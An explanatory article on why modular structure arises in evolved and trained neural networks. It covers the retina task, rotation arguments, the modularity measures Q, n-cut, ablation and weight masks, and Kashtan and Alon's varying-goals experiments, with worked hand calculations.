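# How modularity emerges in trained and evolved neural networks

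## What is a modular neural network, and why is modularity not the default?

A neural network is modular when its units form groups, called modules, whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network. Biologists find modules in metabolism, gene regulation and animal brains, and engineers build them into much of what they design. But programmers seldom design the inside of an artificial neural network by hand. They use a search procedure to find connection strengths with which the network performs well, and the resulting network is often not modular, even when the task splits cleanly into parts. Researchers in evolutionary biology, neuroscience and machine learning have therefore tried to work out what makes modules appear.

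### Units, weights and two ways of finding them

A neural network consists of simple computing elements called units (also neurons or nodes). A unit takes in numbers from other units and multiplies each by the weight of the connection that carried it. It adds up the results, together with a constant of its own called the threshold or bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used networks in which the output of unit j is

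y_j = tanh(20 × (Σ_i w_ij y_i + b_j))

where w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit i and b_j is the threshold. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the factor of 20 makes the transition so steep that most units end up close to one extreme or the other. The units stand in layers: an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. In a feed-forward network each layer receives signals only from the layer before it. A recurrent network also feeds the outputs of its units back in at the next time step.

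An evolutionary algorithm is one way to find good weights. It starts with a population of random networks, then repeatedly mutates them at random, selects those that score best on the task, and copies them into the next generation. Clune and colleagues evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. In each generation, a network had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection, a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and smaller chances of a step up or down in any given weight or threshold. When selection rewards only performance, a network's internal arrangement affects its survival only through its score.

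Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks today, works on a single network. It needs a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss L would change if a weight w rose slightly, and the algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

with η a small step size. The algorithm repeats this many times. As Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, point out, the usual way of training changes only the weights of connections that already exist, whereas evolution can also change which connections there are. In a network that starts out fully connected and trains by gradient descent, modules can therefore show up only as a pattern of large and near-zero weights.

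### Structure and function

The word "modular" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Structural modularity is a property of a network's connections or weights. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) uses this sense, defining modularity as the possibility of decomposing a network into subnetworks based on its connectivity. Functional modularity means that removing one part of the network harms one function and spares the others. The usual test for functional modularity is ablation, in which an experimenter removes or replaces the activity of some units and records what the network can no longer do.

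A network's structure is not a reliable guide to its function, as an experiment by Béna and Goodman (2021) shows in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. Their network had two recurrent halves of 100 units each. Every unit was connected to all the others in its half, and the experimenters controlled how many connections ran between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000. Each half saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if one was odd and one even. The halves had to communicate to solve this, but only to share whether each digit was odd or even, which takes one bit. They could therefore have divided the work, with each half reading its own digit.

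Béna and Goodman then measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout on each half to test which digits could be identified from it, found the 5 per cent of weights that worked best for recognising a given digit and noted which half they lay in, and checked how closely each half's activity followed its own digit. The three measures broadly agreed. Specialisation rose as the cross-connections became fewer, but on two of the measures it began to rise only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the possible cross-connections remained. The standard structural score, Q, runs from 0 to 0.5 for this network, and it could be as high as 0.35 with little or no specialisation. By their formula, a Q of 0.35 corresponds to about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections, so a diagram of the wiring would have shown two distinct clumps.

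This small, hand-built network is enough for a counterexample, but we can't infer from it how often structure and function differ in other networks. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that signals travel over several steps. One connection delivers information to one unit in another module, and the dense wiring there can spread it to all the other units a step later. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) states that structural modules become functional ones only if the multi-step paths through the network also respect the module boundaries.

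### The eight-pixel retina

Much of the research on where modules come from uses one small task. A network receives input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, each either on or off. Each side can show 16 patterns, 8 of which count as an "object", and the list of objects differs slightly between the two sides. In the version called L-AND-R, the network must output yes only if there is an object on both sides. In L-OR-R, an object on either side is enough. Of the 16 × 16 = 256 possible images, the correct output is yes for 64 under L-AND-R and for 192 under L-OR-R. The score is the share of the 256 images that the network classifies correctly.

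Clune and colleagues gave this task to feed-forward networks with eight inputs, hidden layers of at most eight, four and two units, and one output. Each connection could be absent or have a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2, and each threshold was a whole number from −2 to 2. Even a network this small has 129 numbers to set, with five options each, which gives about 10^90 possible networks.

An engineer would readily use one module to detect whether the left four pixels form an object, another to do the same for the right four, and a final unit to combine their outputs. The two detectors need two lists of 16 entries, 32 in all, while a design that ignored the split would have to handle 256 separate cases. This reduction depends on the structure of the task. Ellefsen and colleagues made a control version by picking 64 of the 256 images at random as the targets, and a separate detector for the left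 half is not useful there.

The design is also easy to change. Suppose each detector outputs 1 for an object and −1 for none, and the combining unit adds both outputs, each with a weight of 1, to a threshold. With a threshold of −1, the sum is positive only when both outputs are 1, which is AND. With a threshold of 1, the sum is positive when at least one output is 1, which is OR. Switching between the two tasks requires changing only the threshold, not the detectors.

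Amer and Maul list the general advantages that designers see in such an arrangement. Faults are easier to locate and fix, new functions can go in without disturbing old ones, and each subproblem can have its own solution. They also note drawbacks. Modularity usually adds overhead, somebody has to choose the number and size of the modules, and nobody knows the right decomposition beforehand for most neural network problems, though the retina is an exception.

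Most of these advantages matter only when the task changes or something breaks, so they don't raise a network's score on the 256 images. Clune and colleagues argue similarly that the ability to adapt quickly helps a lineage only in the long run, so natural selection favors it at best indirectly, and perhaps too weakly to account for the modularity of living things. They also searched systematically for good retina networks and found perfect ones across the whole range of modularity. A search that rewards only accuracy scores these networks equally, so it doesn't favor the modular ones.

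### Mixing and unmixing

Modular networks are extremely rare among the networks that solve a task, so a process that selects only for correct outputs is unlikely to produce one. A network with two inputs is enough to show why they are rare.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The units are linear, meaning they only add up their weighted inputs. The task is to copy each input to its own output, so y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. In the modular solution, h₁ carries only x₁, h₂ carries only x₂, and every weight between the two channels is zero.

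Now insert a rotation by 45 degrees after the inputs. The hidden units become

h₁ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂
h₂ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

and the second layer applies the inverse rotation:

y₁ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ = x₁
y₂ = −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ = x₂

(0.71 stands for 1/√2, so the cancellation is exact.) With inputs of 3 and 1, the hidden units hold 1.41 and 2.83, and the outputs are again 3 and 1. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart. But in the rotated network, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Ablating h₁, which means setting it to 0, reveals the difference. In the modular network, the first output drops to 0 and the second stays at 1. In the rotated network, both outputs become 2, so both are wrong.

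Any rotation angle works as well as 45 degrees, but only the four multiples of 90 degrees keep the channels apart. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) describes the general case, in which the first layer can apply any invertible matrix as long as the second applies its inverse. For two inputs, such a matrix has four free numbers, while a matrix that keeps the channels apart has only two, because the others must be zero. For ten inputs, the counts are 100 and 10. Friedlander and colleagues describe modular solutions as having measure zero among the correct ones, which means that a correct solution drawn at random has probability zero of being exactly modular.

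Many practitioners keep weights small by adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss, known as an L2 penalty or weight decay. This penalty does not favor the modular network over the rotated one. In the example, each layer of the modular network has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2. Each layer of the rotated network has four weights whose squares are 0.5, so its sum is also 2. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) explain in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that the L2 penalty is symmetric under rotation, so mixing the channels does not increase it. A penalty on the number of connections would favor the modular network, because it has two connections per layer and the rotated one has four.

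The linear toy model does not carry over exactly to real networks. Once a function such as tanh sits between the layers, a rotation and its inverse no longer cancel, and because the retina networks have whole-number weights, "measure zero" has to be replaced by "a very small fraction". But larger networks have spare units, which allow other ways to mix and unmix. Qian and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 nonlinear units on four unrelated problems, each with its own input and output. Without noise in the units, gradient descent found a non-modular solution.

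The rarity of modular solutions is also only part of the explanation, because a search does not draw correct solutions at random. Friedlander and colleagues evolved linear two-layer networks towards a modular goal and varied only the form of the mutations, so the set of correct solutions stayed the same. The networks reached the goal but stayed non-modular when mutations added a random number to a weight, and became modular when mutations multiplied the weight by a random number. A weight close to zero stays close to zero under multiplication, so lost connections tend to stay lost.

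The rotation removed the separation from the individual units, but not from the network as a whole. In the rotated network, the combination 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ still equals x₁, so removing that combination and leaving everything at right angles to it would damage only the first output. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for hidden separation of this kind in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They took two tasks with no computation in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They tested for double dissociation, which neuroscientists treat as the gold standard. It requires that damage to one part impair the first function and spare the second, and that damage to another part do the reverse. In networks of tanh units, silencing selected units gave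 a dissociation score of 0.00. Silencing directions found after a learned rotation gave 0.37, and using a more flexible linear map gave 0.47. Networks of softplus units reached 0.59 without any rotation.

So a network may be functionally modular in a way that inspecting single units would never reveal. This hidden modularity matters to a researcher who wants to understand the network or intervene in it, but it is less useful to a search that changes one weight at a time. In the rotated example, changing any single weight in the first layer disturbs both outputs, so the search can no longer make the easy switch that the engineer's design allowed.

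The central question is therefore which pressures lead evolution or training to the rare solutions whose parts are separate. The main candidates are goals that change over time, penalties on connections, and noise. The rotated network raises a second question. Its second layer is useful only behind a first layer that applies the matching rotation; behind the plain wires of the modular network, it would turn inputs of 3 and 1 into 2.83 and −1.41. Researchers call this dependence on particular partners co-adaptation, and it is not obvious whether co-adapted parts all end up entangled with one another or form modules of their own.

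## How is modularity measured?

Measures of structural modularity treat a network as a graph, in which each unit is a node and each connection links two nodes. An example small enough to work by hand is a graph with six nodes in two triangles, a–b–c and d–e–f, joined by a connection from c to d. The graph has seven connections, and the obvious way to divide it is to cut the connection between c and d.

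### Q and its normalised form

Newman and Girvan's score, Q, takes a proposed division of the network into modules and adds up one term for each module s:

Q = Σ_s [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

L is the number of connections in the whole network, l_s is the number with both ends in module s, and the degree sum d_s is the number of connection ends attached to the module's units. The fraction l_s/L is the share of connections inside the module, and the squared term is the share expected by chance. This chance baseline assumes that every connection is cut in the middle and the 2L loose ends are rejoined at random. Each end belongs to module s with probability d_s/2L, so both ends of a new connection are in s with about that probability squared. The baseline keeps each unit's number of connections and randomises only its partners.

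Each triangle has three internal connections and a degree sum of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

Other divisions score lower. Putting all six nodes into one module gives 1 − 1 = 0, and moving c to the other triangle's module gives 0.12. The Q of a network usually means the highest value among all possible divisions. Six nodes can be divided in 203 ways, but the number grows so fast that researchers use approximate searches for larger networks, which may miss the best division.

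Raw values of Q are hard to compare between networks. A search for the best division finds a value above zero even in a randomly wired network, because some groups of units are denser than others by luck. The ceiling also varies. For g equally large modules with no connections between them, Q is 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.9 for ten. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, correct for both with a normalised score:

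Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average Q of randomly rewired networks in which every unit keeps its number of connections, and Q_max is the highest Q possible for a network with those connection counts. A Qm of 0 means the network is no more modular than a random one, and a Qm of 1 means it is as modular as it could be.

Listing all the possible wirings gives both baselines for the two triangles. There are 54 ways to connect six nodes so that c and d have three connections each and the others have two. Their average Q is 0.18 and their highest is 0.36, so the two triangles have a Qm of 1. Another of the 54 is a ring of six nodes with one extra connection that cuts off a triangle. Its Q of 0.20 is more than half that of the two triangles, but its Qm is only 0.11.

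### n-cut and spectral clustering

Counting connections is not much help with a network trained by gradient descent, which usually keeps nearly all of them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, therefore used the size of the weights. They took the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the connection and ignored the thresholds. Their score is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a division into k clusters X₁ to X_k it is

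n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

where W(X_i, rest) is the total weight of the connections leaving cluster i, and vol(X_i) is the cluster's degree sum, with weights in place of counts. In the two triangles every connection has a weight of 1, one connection leaves each triangle, and each degree sum is 7. The n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. A low value means a modular network.

Filan and colleagues also give a more intuitive interpretation of the n-cut. If you pick a cluster at random, and then pick one of its connection ends with probability proportional to weight, the chance that this connection leads out of the cluster is n-cut/k, here 1/7. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, adds that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged, and that the formula gives twice the value of the standard definition.

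Unlike Q, n-cut does not subtract the value expected by chance, and the researcher has to choose the number of clusters. In a network with no structure, a cluster that holds one k-th of the weight has about (k − 1)/k of that weight on connections to other clusters, so the n-cut is about k − 1, or 1 for two clusters and 11 for twelve. Filan and colleagues used twelve clusters. On small image classifiers, they got similar results with four, seven and ten, but with two, no network stood out from its controls.

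Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large networks, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with a five-step spectral clustering procedure.

1. Write the connection strengths into a symmetric table A, with A_ij the strength between units i and j. The sum of row i is the degree of unit i.
2. Form the normalised Laplacian, L_norm = D⁻¹(D − A), where D is a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Given a list of numbers, one per unit, L_norm returns each unit's number minus the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
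3. Find the k eigenvectors of L_norm with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that L_norm merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, every unit's number is close to its neighbours' average, so the numbers are nearly equal within a tightly connected group and change mainly across weak links.
4. Use each unit's entries in the k eigenvectors as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
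5. Group the resulting points by k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

For the two triangles with k = 2, the first eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0 and the same entry for every node, so it doesn't help divide the nodes into groups. The second has an eigenvalue of about 0.20, and its entries for a to f are 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. For example, node a's entry is 1 and the entries of its neighbours b and c average 0.80, a difference of 0.20. The k-means step then puts a, b and c in one group and d, e and f in the other.

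A low n-cut can also be misleading. Among networks trained with an L2 penalty, Filan and colleagues occasionally found values near zero because small groups of units had effectively disconnected from the rest, while most of the network remained undivided. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but it means the n-cut partly determined which training runs were included in the study of n-cuts.

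### Why compare a network with its own shuffled weights?

Training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement, and the sizes alone can lower the n-cut. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, some groups of units will be strongly connected by chance. Pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, has the same effect. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, which the networks failed to learn at all, yet pruning 90 per cent of the weights still lowered the n-cut from about 10.3 to 9.3.

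As a control, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the trained network's weights within each layer and ran the clustering again. This changes only the arrangement of the weights, while preserving the architecture and each layer's sparsity and exact set of weights. They made 50 shuffled copies of each network and counted how many had an n-cut as low as the original's. If none did, the probability of such a low value under random arrangement is at most about 1 in 51. In the random-label networks, the shuffled copies also had an average n-cut of 9.3, so sparsity accounted for the whole drop.

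Filan and colleagues say a network has absolute clusterability if its n-cut is low, and relative clusterability if its n-cut is lower than that of its shuffled copies. A network can have one without the other. One group of digit classifiers, trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, had an average n-cut of 9.1, which was lower than that of any untrained network but higher than the 6.5 average of their shuffled copies. Only relative clusterability is evidence that training arranged the weights into groups.

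A stricter control shuffles only the non-zero weights, which preserves the pattern of surviving connections. Comparing the two shuffles separates the effect of which connections pruning removed from the effect of where the large weights lie among the remaining ones. Unlike the baseline in Q, neither shuffle preserves each unit's total connection strength, so a trained network with a few very strongly connected units differs from its shuffled copies in more than modularity.

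### Ablation, weight masks and similarity of response

Functional measures start from what the network does. The most direct is ablation, which means silencing part of the network to see what changes. It gives causal evidence, but the experimenter must first choose which part to test, and redundancy can hide a part's role. If two groups of units can each do a job alone, silencing only one does no harm, so both look irrelevant.

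Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a method that finds the part for a given function. They worked with individual weights, because units can act as mere wires that carry signals for several functions, while the weights do the computing. The method takes a trained network and freezes its weights. Each weight w_i gets a mask b_i, which is 1 to keep the weight or 0 to remove it, so that the network runs with w_i × b_i. Behind each mask is an adjustable number l_i that sets the probability of keeping the weight, initially 0.9. Gradient descent then changes only these numbers, to minimise

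loss on the chosen task + α × Σ_i l_i

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so the weights that remain are the ones needed for the task. Each mask value must be 0 or 1 because fractional values could rescale the weights and produce a different network.

The surviving weights form a subnetwork that is sufficient for the task. To test whether only this task needs them, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, deleting exactly those weights, and test the network again. If the network fails at the original task but still performs another, the two tasks use separate weights. The inverted mask is uninformative when tasks share some of their weights, so the researchers also compute the overlap in two ways. Suppose one task uses 100 weights and another uses 400, including all of those 100. Dividing the number of shared weights by the total number in use gives 100/400 = 0.25. Dividing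 it by the number the smaller task uses gives 100/100 = 1, which shows that one subnetwork lies inside the other.

The size of a subnetwork depends on α, which the researcher chooses, and nobody knows how much overlap to expect for most pairs of tasks. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on drops in performance and don't draw conclusions from the amount of overlap. Also, because a mask is found by search, it shows only that a subnetwork can perform the task. The inverted mask is needed to show that the full network depends on that subnetwork.

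A researcher who has no list of functions can instead group units that behave alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, computed the similarity of every pair of units in a layer, treated the similarities as connection strengths, and searched for the division with the highest Q. The result depends on what "alike" means. Two of their measures are upstream, meaning that they concern how the units respond to inputs:

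- covariance, the extent to which the activities of two units rise and fall together across the images;
- input sensitivity, the extent to which changes to the same pixels affect both units.

The other two are downstream and concern the units' effects:

- output sensitivity, the extent to which two units push the network's outputs in the same or opposite directions;
- the loss Hessian, the extent to which a change in one unit's activity alters the effect of the other on the loss.

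The two families of measures can give different results on the retina task. In the engineer's design for L-AND-R, the left and right detectors receive different pixels, so upstream measures place them in different groups. But each detector adds its output to the same sum with the same weight, so their output sensitivities are identical.

Lange and colleagues used each measure with and without normalisation, for a total of eight. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 30 settings of three regularisers, and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. The clusters agreed well within the upstream family and within the downstream family but agreed little between the two, although the researchers had expected all eight measures to find roughly the same clusters.

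The comparison with 500 untrained networks complicates this result. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present before training, so it may come more from the architecture or the formulas than from learning. Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training, and training slightly narrowed the gap between the families. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution, in which case the measures could reasonably disagree. A task with known parts, such as the retina task, would be a fairer test. Q is also hard to interpret here because its baseline comes from the theory of randomly connected graphs, and it is not obvious how much similarity between units should count as chance. Redundancy can also raise Q, as when units become near-copies of one another.

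### Does structural modularity bring functional specialisation?

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) expands the earlier experiment with the two-part network described in the previous section. It keeps the two recurrent modules and the odd-or-even task but also varies the size of the modules, the data, and the routes into and out of the network.

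In the basic version each module had 25 units, all connected to one another, and a fraction p of the possible connections ran between the modules in each direction. The formula for Q then becomes simple. With n units per module there are 2n² internal connections and 2pn² between modules, so a share 1/(1 + p) is internal. Chance accounts for half, and

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Each module had its own output, and the module with the highest single output value supplied the answer. This kept the modules from exchanging information at the output stage.

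Two of the three measures of specialisation were again probing, with a readout trained on one module's activity, and the correlation between that activity and each digit. The third was now ablation, in which Béna and Goodman trained a classifier on both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded how well the classifier still recognised each digit. In the preprint of the paper, Béna and Goodman (2024) combine the readings in the same way for all three measures. They rescale each reading so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1, then subtract a module's reading for the second digit from its reading for the first. The network's specialisation is half the difference between the two modules' results. Suppose probing one module identifies the first digit 95 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 10 per cent. The rescaled readings are 0.94 and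 0.44, a difference of 0.5. If the other module has the same readings with the digits swapped, the network scores 0.5 out of 1.

As before, specialisation was weak even at a Q above 0.4, when fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist. All three measures rose steeply only near the maximum Q. Structural modularity therefore does not in general guarantee functional specialisation. Accuracy rose with the number of cross-connections, so the most specialised networks were less accurate.

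Whether specialisation appeared depended on the task, the resources and the architecture:

- The two digits had to vary independently. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, specialisation faded, since a module could then guess the other's digit from its own. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two separate sets, so that skill at one subtask was of less use for the other.
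- Resources had to be scarce. Small modules and few cross-connections both favoured specialisation. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of cross-connections mattered most. When both modules saw both digits, the size of the modules mattered most, and they specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both.
- Separate inputs favoured specialisation, and so did a bottleneck of five units before the output. A shared output helped as well. With separate outputs, one module often took over all the decisions, for which it needed to know both digits.

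When one module takes over, the two arguably still divide the labour, with one making the decision and the other supplying context. The three measures don't detect this division because Béna and Goodman designed them around a different one, in which each module handles one digit.

Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single pair of digits. With many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the images were noisy, so that each time step brought new information, specialisation kept declining. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules specialised in the visible digit until the second appeared. A single score for a recurrent network therefore depends on when the experimenter measures it.

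Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may be a poor measure of structure and that they did not systematically test alternatives. They also fixed the modules in advance, so they could have missed specialised groups that cut across the two halves. But another experiment supports the conclusion that a separable task is not enough. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to hold two independent items in memory. Units in both predefined groups responded to a mixture of the items unless training also minimised the mutual information between the groups (how much one group's activity reveals about the other's). With that pressure, the groups specialised in function before their wiring separated.

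### What each measure licenses

The two copying networks from the previous section show how the measures differ. One has separate channels, and the other mixes its inputs by a rotation. We can calculate the measures by hand for both, assuming the inputs vary independently and by the same amount.

| Measure | Modular network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.5 | 0 |
| n-cut, two clusters | 0 | 1 |
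| Ablating h₁ | harms one output | harms both outputs |
| Weights shared by the masks for y₁ and y₂ | none | none |
| Similarity of h₁ and h₂, by any of the four measures | 0 | 0 |

The rotated network scores as thoroughly mixed on Q, n-cut and ablation, but weight masks and unit similarity don't distinguish it from the modular one. The mask result is the least expected. If a mask deletes both weights from x₂, each hidden unit holds 0.71x₁, and y₁ is still exactly x₁. The first output therefore needs only four weights, and the second needs only the other four.

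Csordás and colleagues argue that disjoint subnetworks protect a network from interference, because changing the weights behind one function leaves the others unchanged. The rotated network is a counterexample. Raising the weight from x₁ to h₁, which belongs only to the first output's mask, from 0.71 to 0.81 changes the outputs for inputs of 3 and 1 from 3 and 1 to 3.21 and 0.79, so both are wrong. Deleting the first output's weights together leaves the second output intact only because their effects on it cancel. We can therefore conclude from disjoint masks that one function can be removed without harming the other, but not that further training on one will leave the other unchanged.

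A high Qm, or an n-cut below that of the shuffled copies, is evidence of how the connections are arranged. It does not show that the groups do different things, and a poor score does not rule out functional separation. Ablation is better evidence about function. If silencing a part harms one function and spares another, the network in its present state needs that part for the first function. If silencing it has no effect, the part may be useless or may have a backup, and silencing it together with other parts can help distinguish these cases.

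Similarity of response supports the narrowest claim, that some units respond alike or have similar effects, and the researcher must specify which of the two is meant. Two dissimilar units can still both be necessary for the same function. In the rotated network, h₁ and h₂ have a similarity of zero, but each output requires both.

None of these scores measures evolvability, which is how quickly a network adapts to a new goal, although many explanations of modularity rely on it. An experimenter has to measure evolvability separately, by changing the goal and counting the generations or training steps until performance recovers.

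## Do changing goals produce modules?

Modular networks are easy to change, but a search that rewards only accuracy on a fixed task does not reward this. Kashtan and Alon therefore simulated evolution with a goal that switched every 20 generations. Each goal combined the same subgoals in a different way, a scheme they called modularly varying goals. The networks that evolved this way were much more modular than those that evolved under a fixed goal.

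### Logic circuits and retinas

The first experiment used circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. With enough of these gates, an engineer can build any logical function. The fixed goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The circuit therefore had to output 1 when X differed from Y and Z also differed from W. Mutations rewired the connections between gates, and the wiring could include feedback loops. The networks evolved on separate "islands", and every 10 generations copies of the 50 best from each island replaced eliminated networks on the others.

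Circuits that evolved under this fixed goal had a Qm of 0.12, close to the value of 0 for random wiring. In the other treatment, the goal alternated between the function above and

(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

and Qm rose to 0.54. Kashtan and Alon found a weaker effect in four-layer neural networks on the eight-pixel retina task. Under a fixed goal these reached a Qm of 0.15, and when the goal alternated between L-AND-R and L-OR-R, they reached 0.35.

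Changing goals also made evolution faster. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises simulations that compared the median number of generations needed to reach a perfect solution from random starting networks under fixed and varying goals. The speedup, which is the time under a fixed goal (T_FG) divided by the time under varying goals, grew roughly as T_FG to the power of 0.7 for logic circuits. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speedup is about five times larger, and it takes only about twice as long under varying goals.

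### Why a switch favours separate parts

Kashtan and colleagues show a typical circuit from each treatment. The circuit from the fixed goal has 10 gates and no recognisable parts. The circuit from the alternating goals has 11 gates in three modules. Two of the modules each compute an XOR, and the third computes AND or OR, depending on the current goal.

We can build a circuit with the same number of gates by hand. Four gates are enough for an XOR:

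g₁ = NAND(X, Y)
g₂ = NAND(X, g₁)
g₃ = NAND(Y, g₁)
a = NAND(g₂, g₃)

With X = 1 and Y = 0, the gates output 1, 0, 1 and 1, so a is 1 as required. Another four gates compute b from Z and W in the same way. The remaining three gates combine a and b. For OR, they are

h₁ = NAND(a, a)
h₂ = NAND(b, b)
output = NAND(h₁, h₂)

The first two gates invert a and b, so the output is 0 only when both a and b are 0. If one input of h₁ moves from a to b, and one input of h₂ moves from b to a, both gates compute NAND(a, b). The last gate inverts this, which gives AND. Two connections have changed, the same number as in Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuit, and the eight XOR gates are unchanged.

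Evolution can also move easily between the two solutions. The OR circuit gives the right answer for AND on 8 of the 16 possible inputs. If a mutation moves the first of the two connections, the output equals b, which is right on 12 inputs. Moving the second connection makes the circuit right on all 16. Each mutation improves the score, so selection can favour them one at a time. In a circuit whose gates serve both halves of the problem, a mutation that corrects some wrong answers will often make some right answers wrong.

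When a goal switches often, evolvability helps a lineage in the short run, which answers the objection that it helps only in the long run. Just before a switch, a modular circuit and a non-modular one may both have perfect scores. Just after it, both are wrong on half the inputs and have 20 generations to recover. A lineage two mutations away from the new solution usually outcompetes one 20 mutations away, and this recurs after every switch. Kashtan and Alon suggest that over many switches the population moves to a region of network space where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular networks. But selection favors the closeness of the solutions, not modularity itself, so a non-modular circuit that could change between AND and OR in a few mutations would do just as well.

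Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. In the first, the goal switched between unrelated functions, and the populations generally failed to adapt and did not become modular, so change alone is not enough. In the second, Kashtan and Alon started with modular circuits and kept the goal fixed. When selection also favoured small circuits, the modularity disappeared within tens of generations. Kashtan and colleagues attribute such losses to the large number of possible connections between modules, which means that some mutation can almost always raise fitness while making the circuit less modular.

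A small circuit can still be modular. AND needs only two gates, a NAND followed by an inverter, so a modular circuit for the fixed goal can also have 10 gates. But it is just one of many circuits of that size, most of which are probably non-modular. The eleventh gate is useful only because it makes the switch to OR easy, so it is unnecessary under a fixed goal.

### What the solvable model proves

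Simulations can show that modules appear under varying goals, but they don't prove why. Kashtan and colleagues therefore looked for the simplest system with the same behaviour that they could solve exactly. Their "organism" is a square table of numbers, the matrix A, which turns a list of N inputs, v, into a list of N outputs, u = Av. Each entry a_ij is the strength of the effect of input j on output i. A goal consists of k pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The fitness of a matrix is

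F(A) = F₀ − ε Σ a_ij² − Σ |Av − u|²

The first sum is the penalty for maintaining connections, and the second is the squared error summed over the pairs in the goal. The constant ε is small, so getting the outputs right matters much more than reducing the connection penalty. Evolution is simple hill-climbing, in which each entry changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness with respect to that entry.

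When N = 2 and the first goal, G₁, is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), the first output is right only if the first row of the matrix satisfies a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The solutions form a line that includes the modular row (1, 0) and the mixed row (0.5, 0.5). The mixed row has a smaller penalty because its squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The same holds for the second row, so the fittest matrix has 0.5 in all four places. Evolution under a fixed goal therefore ends at a non-modular solution.

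Hill-climbing moves the matrix toward the line at a rate of 2(2 + ε), because the error drives it there, and then along the line at a rate of 2ε, because only the cost still affects it. With ε = 0.01, the second movement is about 200 times slower.

Now suppose the goal alternates between G₁ and G₂, where G₂ requires leaving (1, −1) unchanged. The solutions for the first row under G₂ form a different line, a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. If the row starts at (0, 0) and we ignore the small cost, it moves straight to the nearest point on the first line, (0.5, 0.5), under G₁. When the goal switches, it moves straight to the nearest point on the second line, (1, 0). This point lies on both lines, so the row stays there through further switches. The second row reaches (0, 1) in the same way, which makes the matrix fully modular. The direction in which a row changes slowly under one goal is the direction in which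 it changes quickly under the other.

The general proof follows the same logic. A goal with k independent inputs fixes each row of the matrix in k directions and leaves N − k directions free. Only the small penalty acts in the free directions, so convergence takes time of order 1/ε. If the goals together contain N independent inputs, no direction is free, so convergence is fast and only one matrix can satisfy every goal. Kashtan and colleagues chose goals that share a modular solution, so evolution must reach it. They prove this for the limit of very rapid switching, in which alternating between goals is equivalent to maximising their average fitness.

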